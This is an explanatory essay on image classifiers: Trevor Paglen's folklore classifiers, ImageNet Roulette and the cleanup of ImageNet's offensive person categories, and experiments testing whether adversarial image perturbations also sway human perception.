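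### Classifiers for omens and monsters

Face detectors look for something that plainly exists. The American artist Trevor Paglen asked what happens when the categories themselves are peculiar. For Adversarially Evolved Hallucinations, a series begun in 2017, he trained classifiers on themes from folklore, literature and psychoanalysis, then used them to guide an image generator. Paglen and Downey (2024), in *Influencing machines*, go through the procedure:

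1. Choose a theme and some categories that belong to it. "Omens and Portents", for example, includes comets, eclipses, rainbows and black cats.
2. Collect pictures for each category and discard those that don't show it.
3. Train a classifier to tell the categories apart.
4. Start a second network, the generator, which at first produces random noise.
5. Give its image to the classifier, which returns a confidence for the category wanted.
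6. Adjust the generator to raise that confidence, and repeat from step 5.

Paglen calls this a generative adversarial network. In the usual kind, the first network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The first network Paglen describes scores categories instead, so his method is more like the search that produced the fooling images.

The choice of categories limits a classifier's possible answers. Paglen gives the example of a model whose only categories are comets and black cats. It might label a plate a comet because of its ellipses, and a keyboard a black cat because it is black and white. Adding "plate" to the categories could correct the first answer without changing the picture, much as a better caption did for the apple labelled "iPod".

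In *Evolved Hallucinations*, Paglen describes the omens model as seeing a world that contains only omens, which is true only in a loose sense. The network learns to separate comets from black cats, but nothing in its training identifies either as an omen. An astronomer who put the same pictures under the same labels would get the same kind of classifier. The idea of an omen comes from Paglen, who chose which categories to group together and titled the results.

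Paglen points out that training twice on the same data can give different results, and a review in the magazine Photograph says that he chose which of the machines' "mistakes" to exhibit. The blurry, unsettling *Vampire* is therefore weak evidence about how classifiers in general represent things. It better demonstrates that someone chose the labels, which is easy to forget when they are "tabby cat" and "school bus".

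Paglen more broadly criticizes "machine realism", his term for the assumption that pictures correspond simply to things and that the world divides neatly into categories. He says a classifier shown René Magritte's painting of a pipe, captioned with the words "This is not a pipe" in French, will invariably label it "pipe". That is too strong, since CLIP compares an image with captions supplied by the user, who could include "a painting of a pipe with words under it".

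His point holds better for a classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels. Quartz repeats his example of a network trained on ImageNet that labelled Manet's *Olympia*, a painting of a naked woman on a bed, "burrito". None of the thousand labels fits her, so the network was bound to give a wrong answer, though not necessarily "burrito".

### ImageNet Roulette

The full ImageNet has far more labels for people than the thousand-category set. It holds about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, whose names come from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in 1985. In 2019, Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford launched a website where anyone could upload a photograph to a classifier trained only on ImageNet's "person" categories.

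Crawford and Paglen explain in *Excavating AI* that the program first ran a face detector. If it found a face, it passed the face to the classifier and returned the photograph with a box and a label. If it found none, it classified the whole scene. According to the project's website, *ImageNet Roulette*, they had dropped proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures. Barber (2019) reports in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* that this left 2,395 categories.

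Some answers were sensible, such as "politician" for John F. Kennedy and "newsreader" for the broadcaster Diane Sawyer, both mentioned in Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*. Other answers were insults. In *Humans Categorise Humans*, Goriunova (2020) describes uploading a selfie taken in pyjamas and getting "creep, weirdo", then the same label again in daylight. Goriunova also reports a racial slur for an Asian American journalist and "rapist" for a Black man.

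Such reports can't show how often the program gave insulting labels, or whether it gave them to some groups more than others, because users were more likely to share a shocking label than a dull one. The training set is better evidence because its labels don't depend on who uploaded what. In it, Crawford and Paglen found pictures of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob". The app made people notice labels that had been public for ten years.

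### What the maintainers removed

ImageNet's maintainers had already started their own review. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to flag any of the 2,832 person categories that were offensive, or that might offend when misapplied, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 categories, which contained 600,040 images.

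Online workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 labels brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team recommended using only the 158 labels that scored 4 or more for training. ImageNet (2021) later announced that it had removed the rejected categories from the full dataset.

Goriunova describes this work as a response to ImageNet Roulette, but Yang and colleagues say that their project began in September 2018 and that they disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, months before the app became famous. *Computer vision in tactical AI art* (2024) calls the claim that the app caused the removals "purely conjectural". The attention may have affected when and how the team announced its findings, but no evidence establishes that.

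The clean-up was also incomplete. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found 25,593 images from removed categories still in the dataset under other labels. For instance, pictures once labelled "cover girl" now appear under "G-string". The surviving person categories include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking, and "rapper", which contains only pictures of Black men.

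### How much the person labels matter

The main objection to ImageNet Roulette is that hardly anyone used these labels. The standard thousand categories include only three for people, and Barber reports that the more widely used models were typically trained on that smaller set. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* quotes Crawford agreeing that the person category was rarely used. The artists had to train a special classifier to get the insults, so the app is not evidence that ordinary ImageNet classifiers produce them.

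Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 publicly available models that had trained on some version of the larger dataset. Of the 20 that dated from after the clean-up, only one had used the cleaned version, so the old labels stayed in circulation. But developers usually give such a model a new final layer before using it for another task, and it can then no longer output the label "snob". The survey didn't test whether the old labels left any trace in the rest of the network.

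A less obvious problem affects the thousand-category set, where a later check found faces in 17% of the images, mostly in categories unrelated to people. A classifier can learn to associate an object with the kinds of people who tend to appear beside it, and Barber mentions that one team found a link between Black people and the label "basketball". For this reason, Alexander Wong, a computer scientist who has studied biases in ImageNet, wanted the maintainers to look beyond the person categories. Barber thinks such associations are more likely to have reached widely used models than anything in the person labels.

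### Wrong answers and objectionable categories

One way to tell a recognition error from an objection to the category itself is to ask whether perfect accuracy would resolve the complaint. The complaint in Cloud Face would be resolved if the detector never marked a cloud as a face. The objection to "debtor" would remain even if a classifier always agreed with the dataset, because a photograph doesn't show what someone owes. The classifier would only be repeating what the labellers had guessed from clothes or surroundings.

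Yang and colleagues have some evidence on this. They trained a ResNet-34 on 143 of the categories that the students hadn't flagged and compared its accuracy with the workers' ratings. These are four of the categories:

| Category | Ease of picturing (1–5) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92 |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40 |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5 |
| Ancient (a person of ancient times) | 2.5 | 89 |

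The network did well on "ancient" because many of the pictures showed old artefacts, sometimes with no person in the picture. It did badly on "bridegroom" partly because ImageNet has two nearly identical categories with that name. The network's accuracy on a category therefore doesn't show whether the category describes something visible in a person.

Despite their dispute, the maintainers and the artists agree that removing offensive labels isn't enough. Yang and colleagues write that "safe" only means a label isn't offensive, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible, useless or unethical. They would judge each use separately, and say that identifying swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified. Crawford and Paglen go further, arguing that collecting, sorting and labelling images is political at every step, so deleting offensive terms can't fix it.

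Their case is convincing for labels such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac", and needs no experiment, because applying them means judging a stranger from a snapshot. It is much weaker for labels such as "apple", which they call reasonably uncontroversial. Someone chose to include apples, but that choice harms nobody in the photograph.

Crawford and Paglen also made mistakes in describing datasets. In *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, Lyons (2020) objects to their account of JAFFE, a set of photographs he helped make of Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen say that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions. Lyons replies that his team made it to study how people perceive expressions, and that others later adopted it for training.

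Lyons also objects that they exhibited the women's faces in Milan and Paris without asking them, while criticising others for using photographs without consent. Crawford had said that anyone who recognised their face could have it removed, but Lyons argues that consent has to come first. A photograph of one of the women later went on sale at Getty Images, and Lyons spent several days getting it taken down.

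## People shown the same manipulated images

An image counts as adversarial only if people would label it differently from the model, and researchers have often assumed that they would. Experiments since 2018 have found that a perturbation towards an answer such as "dog" can also make people slightly more likely to choose that answer. These results suggest that human and machine vision have more in common than the panda example implies. The size of the effect depends heavily on the images, the viewing time and the answers that participants could choose from.

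### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues showed people each image for only about 63 milliseconds. People make more mistakes with so little time, so even a weak influence on their answers becomes measurable. The short exposure also limits feedback between brain areas, and ordinary CNNs have no such feedback. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten CNNs at once, because images that fool many models are more likely to fool another. They also gave the CNNs an extra first layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbation size, 32/255, was large enough to notice but rarely stopped anyone with unlimited time from recognising the object.

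The 38 participants chose between two labels for each image: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Ten flashes of random pattern followed each image. Because any added noise might cause mistakes, the researchers also tested each perturbation turned upside down, which made it just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original perturbations fooled those networks 57 to 89% of the time.

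People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the original perturbations.

A person who calls an altered cat a dog may do so only because the alteration made the cat harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included images for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" that participants had to label as a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of labels, participants chose the targeted label more than half the time. The perturbations evidently pushed people towards a particular label, at least when the correct one was unavailable.

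Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time might resist such images because of feedback in the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online without a time limit, and people still made more mistakes with the original perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). But a perturbation of that size may simply hide the parts of the animal that people need to see to identify it.

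### Which of two pictures looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations, with ε from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often they chose the models' answer, in percentage points above the 50% expected by chance.

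| Original photograph | The two copies | Participants | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | One more and one less cat-like to the models | 389 | 3–5 |
| Another object | One perturbed towards "cat", one with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5–7 |
| Another object | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards a different label | 389 | 5–7 |

Each design makes up for a weakness in another. A perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like only by sharpening the picture. Comparing the perturbation with a flipped version of itself equalises their strength, but one may still be easier to see. In the last design, participants saw the same pair with two questions, such as which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, which neither sharpness nor visible distortion can explain.

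The effect was small and grew with ε. It was detectable even at ε = 2, where participants in the last design chose the models' answer 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation had determined some choices and the rest had been random, it would have determined 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

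A perturbation can affect which of two altered cat pictures a person picks as more truck-like without making them mistake the cat for a truck. Suppose a person's impression of how truck-like a picture is varies randomly from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of 1. If a perturbation raises the average impression of one copy by 0.07, the person will choose that copy 52% of the time. Everything else in the photograph affects both copies equally, so it cancels out. To mistake the cat for a truck, the person would need more evidence for "truck" than for "cat". If the evidence for "cat" exceeds the evidence for "truck" by 5, an extra 0.07 for "truck" makes practically no difference. People made few mistakes when labeling single images from these experiments, even at ε = 16.

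Participants also compared perturbations from CNNs with those from vision transformers and more often chose the transformers' version as closer to the target. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with this difference. But perturbations from both kinds of network influenced people, so the overlap can't come mainly from a CNN's rough resemblance to the visual parts of the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both pick up subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the account based on non-robust features, although it suggests some of those features also slightly affect people.

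### Guessing the machine's label

Fooling images differ because they contain no real object that could outweigh the pattern. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In one of the eight experiments, they instead asked participants what the picture was. The images included evolved patterns and static from Nguyen and colleagues, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise, and three-dimensional objects with adversarial surfaces.

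Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants matched the machine on average. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Images and choice of answers | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
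|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Evolved patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, asked "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static, one of eight images for each label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
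| Three-dimensional objects, two labels | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. The actual figure was 88%, so participants were not just guessing, but none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half the images.

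### Harder wrong answers

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people had ruled out labels by colour or simple shape. One pattern, which AlexNet labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve, so someone choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can get it right from the colour alone. The researchers therefore offered lighter, missile and table lamp as the other answers, which can all contain a similar orange shape. Across ten images with four answers each, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with these competing ones. Guessing would give 25%.

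The researchers picked competing labels by eye that people might choose, so agreement was likely to fall. But AlexNet's thousand labels also included these, and it still assigned more than 99% confidence to its original label. To people, the orange curve looked about equally like several objects. White's survey has the same weakness as the test with random alternatives, because students matched ink prints to four very different labels.

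The choice of images mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five patterns for each label. When Dujmović and colleagues used the pattern that an earlier group had found most like its label, agreement was well above chance. With the least similar pattern, agreement fell below chance, although the network was equally confident about both. They also made their own images, which looked like television static, and asked people which of three best matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

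Their last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. If networks agree because they have found something people can also see, people should do better on such images. When given competing labels, people did slightly worse than chance. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network did so about 10% of the time. How well an image transfers between networks is therefore a poor guide to what people will see in it.

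Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They doubted that people would find the gibbon in the panda image even if it were one of two choices, but argued that a failure to do so would be weak evidence about how people recognise objects, since such perturbations can be too faint for the eye to see or even for the screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main explanation, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could match to their labels and others that they couldn't. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people easily see but disregard.

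Zhou and Firestone also point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A snakeskin shoe looks like a snake, but nobody mistakes it for one. A forced-choice test gives people little room to express this distinction, and a fixed list of labels limits a classifier in the same way. Forced-choice tests also count lucky guesses as recognition, which is why Borji let people answer that they couldn't tell.

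### Perturbations that change what people see

None of the networks in these experiments was adversarially trained, except one of the two that Elsayed and colleagues used to check their images. Adversarial training makes a network resist small perturbations, so an attack on it must change the image in some other way. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether those changes affect people. They made perturbations using an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it, then showed the images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. Participants chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

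The researchers limited the total change to an image, using the same measure as Ilyas and colleagues. At a limit of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people. When the perturbations came from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Changing the photograph by the same amount towards a real picture of the target category had no such effect.

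Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same scale, and random noise of size 30 doesn't affect how well people recognise images. But a change of 30, spread evenly over the image, is about 20 steps per value on the 0–255 scale, ten times the smallest perturbation in the paired-picture experiments. The change is easy to see, and it often gives the dog a recognisable part of another animal. The result is surprising because such a limited change can do this, and because a classifier can find the change without any data from people.

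The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on seeing the image only briefly. People needed a perturbation roughly twice as large as a second robust network did to be misled equally often. More adversarial training wasn't always better, since a network trained against larger perturbations was less efficient at changing people's answers.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that smaller attacks on a robust classifier can also mislead people. For 39% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the researchers judged invalid, the classifier gave the same wrong answer as most of the human raters, though there were only three raters, all from the research team. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a lecture audience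 that, like the model, called an attacked image of a house a road and an attacked image of the sea a mountain. This anecdote involves only two small images and a short list of possible answers, but it is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result.

The pattern may extend to models of the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used networks to model human brain scans and found that targeted perturbations followed brain-like directions in robust versions of the models but not in standard ones. How such perturbations affect the brain itself is still unknown.

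### Images on which two models disagree

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people's judgements also change when a robust model alters an image towards a new category. Even if they do, people might place the boundary between categories somewhere different from the model. To find out, an experimenter needs images that the candidate models classify differently, and few ordinary photographs meet this requirement. If two models each match people on 95% of photographs, they can disagree with each other on at most 10%.

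Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could agree with people on nearly every ordinary test photograph for a reason that has nothing to do with animals.

Researchers have created images, called controversial stimuli, that one model labels, say, 7 and another labels 3. A person who sees only one digit can't agree with both models, so any clear answer is evidence against at least one of them. Unlike tests with adversarial examples, this method doesn't require assuming that an image's original label is still correct after the image is changed.

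Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images to make pictures that two classifiers labelled differently, then asked people what they saw. When both models were ordinary digit classifiers, the pictures usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both as models of human vision. A generative model with a separate description of each digit best predicted people's answers on digits, but no model fully explained them.

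Reznik and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet and to four robust classifiers: two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). Earlier searches that changed pixels directly had often produced images that people couldn't recognise when both models were robust. Such images reveal less about how a model separates lions from racing cars, because a classifier's training doesn't teach it to separate either from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet:

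1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Generate 22 images from slightly different settings of the generator.
3. Score each image by how confident both classifiers are in their own targets.
4. Move the settings towards those of the best images, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run the search eight times from different starting points and keep the three images with the strongest disagreement.

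With p₁ and p₂ for the two classifiers' confidences, the search lowers

loss = −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

If the confidences are 0.97 and 0.95, the loss is 0.08. If the second classifier also labels the image a lion and gives "race car" a confidence of only 0.10, the loss is 2.33. The search can therefore succeed only if both classifiers give their target labels high confidence. Eight labels give 56 ordered pairs, and four classifiers give six pairs, so keeping three images for each combination produced 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

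### People agree with one another, but not with the models

Ten people judged each image, choosing between the two target labels and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each predictor matched a single participant's choice, in per cent.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Made to divide it from another model | 48.6–51.3 |
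| Majority of the other participants | The same | 85.0–86.8 |
| Each of the four models | Made to divide two of the other models | 64.6–72.0 |
| Each of 17 further robust models | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2 (average 67.3) |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3 |

The near-chance scores in the first row had to average about 50%, however good or bad the four models are. Each image was made so that two of the models give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. But no single model stood out. If one model's boundaries had matched people's, participants would have tended to choose its answer over that of each other model. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose answers followed one of the models, with a realistic amount of disagreement among them. That model scored 85.5 to 87.9%.

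This is a severe test because the search targets images where one model's basis for a label differs from another's. A classifier could pass only if its decision boundaries were close enough to people's that the search found mostly the other model's mistakes. The scores don't measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, where all four models do far better than chance.

Poor images don't explain why the models and people disagreed so often. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the models matched them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time. The models predicted 48.0 to 52.6% of the choices that participants called certain, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted at least 92.6%. When Reznik and colleagues also accounted for how confident the models and people were, the two CNNs corresponded weakly with people, while the transformers showed no clear correspondence.

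The 17 further models give a better idea of the general gap, because the search didn't target them. Their average of 67.3% is clearly above chance, so robust models judge these images somewhat as people do, but it is 14 points below the agreement between two individual people. The images were still chosen to divide similar models, so the gap would probably be smaller on random images.

Among the 17 models, neither robust accuracy nor ordinary accuracy was clearly related to agreement with people. Of the original four, ResNet-101 has the lowest robust accuracy and Swin-L the highest, but ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than Swin-L did on images designed to make other models disagree.

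Part of the mismatch is specific to each model, which is why the models did so much worse on images that targeted them. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found the same with another kind of image, which a network represents almost exactly as it does a natural picture. People often couldn't recognise these images, and neither could other networks.

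Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain to find the peculiarities that person may have. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closer by adjusting digit classifiers to the past answers of 18 individuals. They then generated digits that one person should read as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7. When two people split between the intended answers, they split in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than with digits made without this adjustment. Individual differences are therefore partly predictable, but the participants in Reznik and colleagues' study still agreed with one another far more than with the models.

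### Sensitivity is not categorisation

These results are compatible because people and networks can be sensitive to the same feature without sorting images the same way. A person and a network share a sensitivity if changing the feature shifts their answers in the same direction. They categorise images alike only if they also give similar weight to all the other features, including any that one of them ignores. People seem to combine evidence differently from most networks, since they lose less accuracy when shuffling or filtering removes a cue from a photograph.

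Elsayed and colleagues came across a feature that could produce such a difference. They left out pictures with large green lawns from the cat and dog sessions, because almost all of them showed dogs. Suppose a person answers "dog" when ears + snout is more than 1 and otherwise "cat", while a classifier uses ears + lawn. Each number measures how dog-like that part of the picture is:

| Image | Ears | Snout | Lawn | Person | Classifier |
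|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5, cat | 0.5, cat |
| Ears changed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1, dog | 1.1, dog |
| Lawn changed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5, cat | 1.2, dog |

A perturbation that changes the ears persuades both the person and the network, as many perturbations made using robust networks did in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. A search for images on which the two disagree would find changes to the lawn instead. The paired-picture experiments detect an even weaker overlap, because a person whose dog score rose from 0.50 to 0.51 would still answer "cat" every time but might pick that copy as the more dog-like of two.
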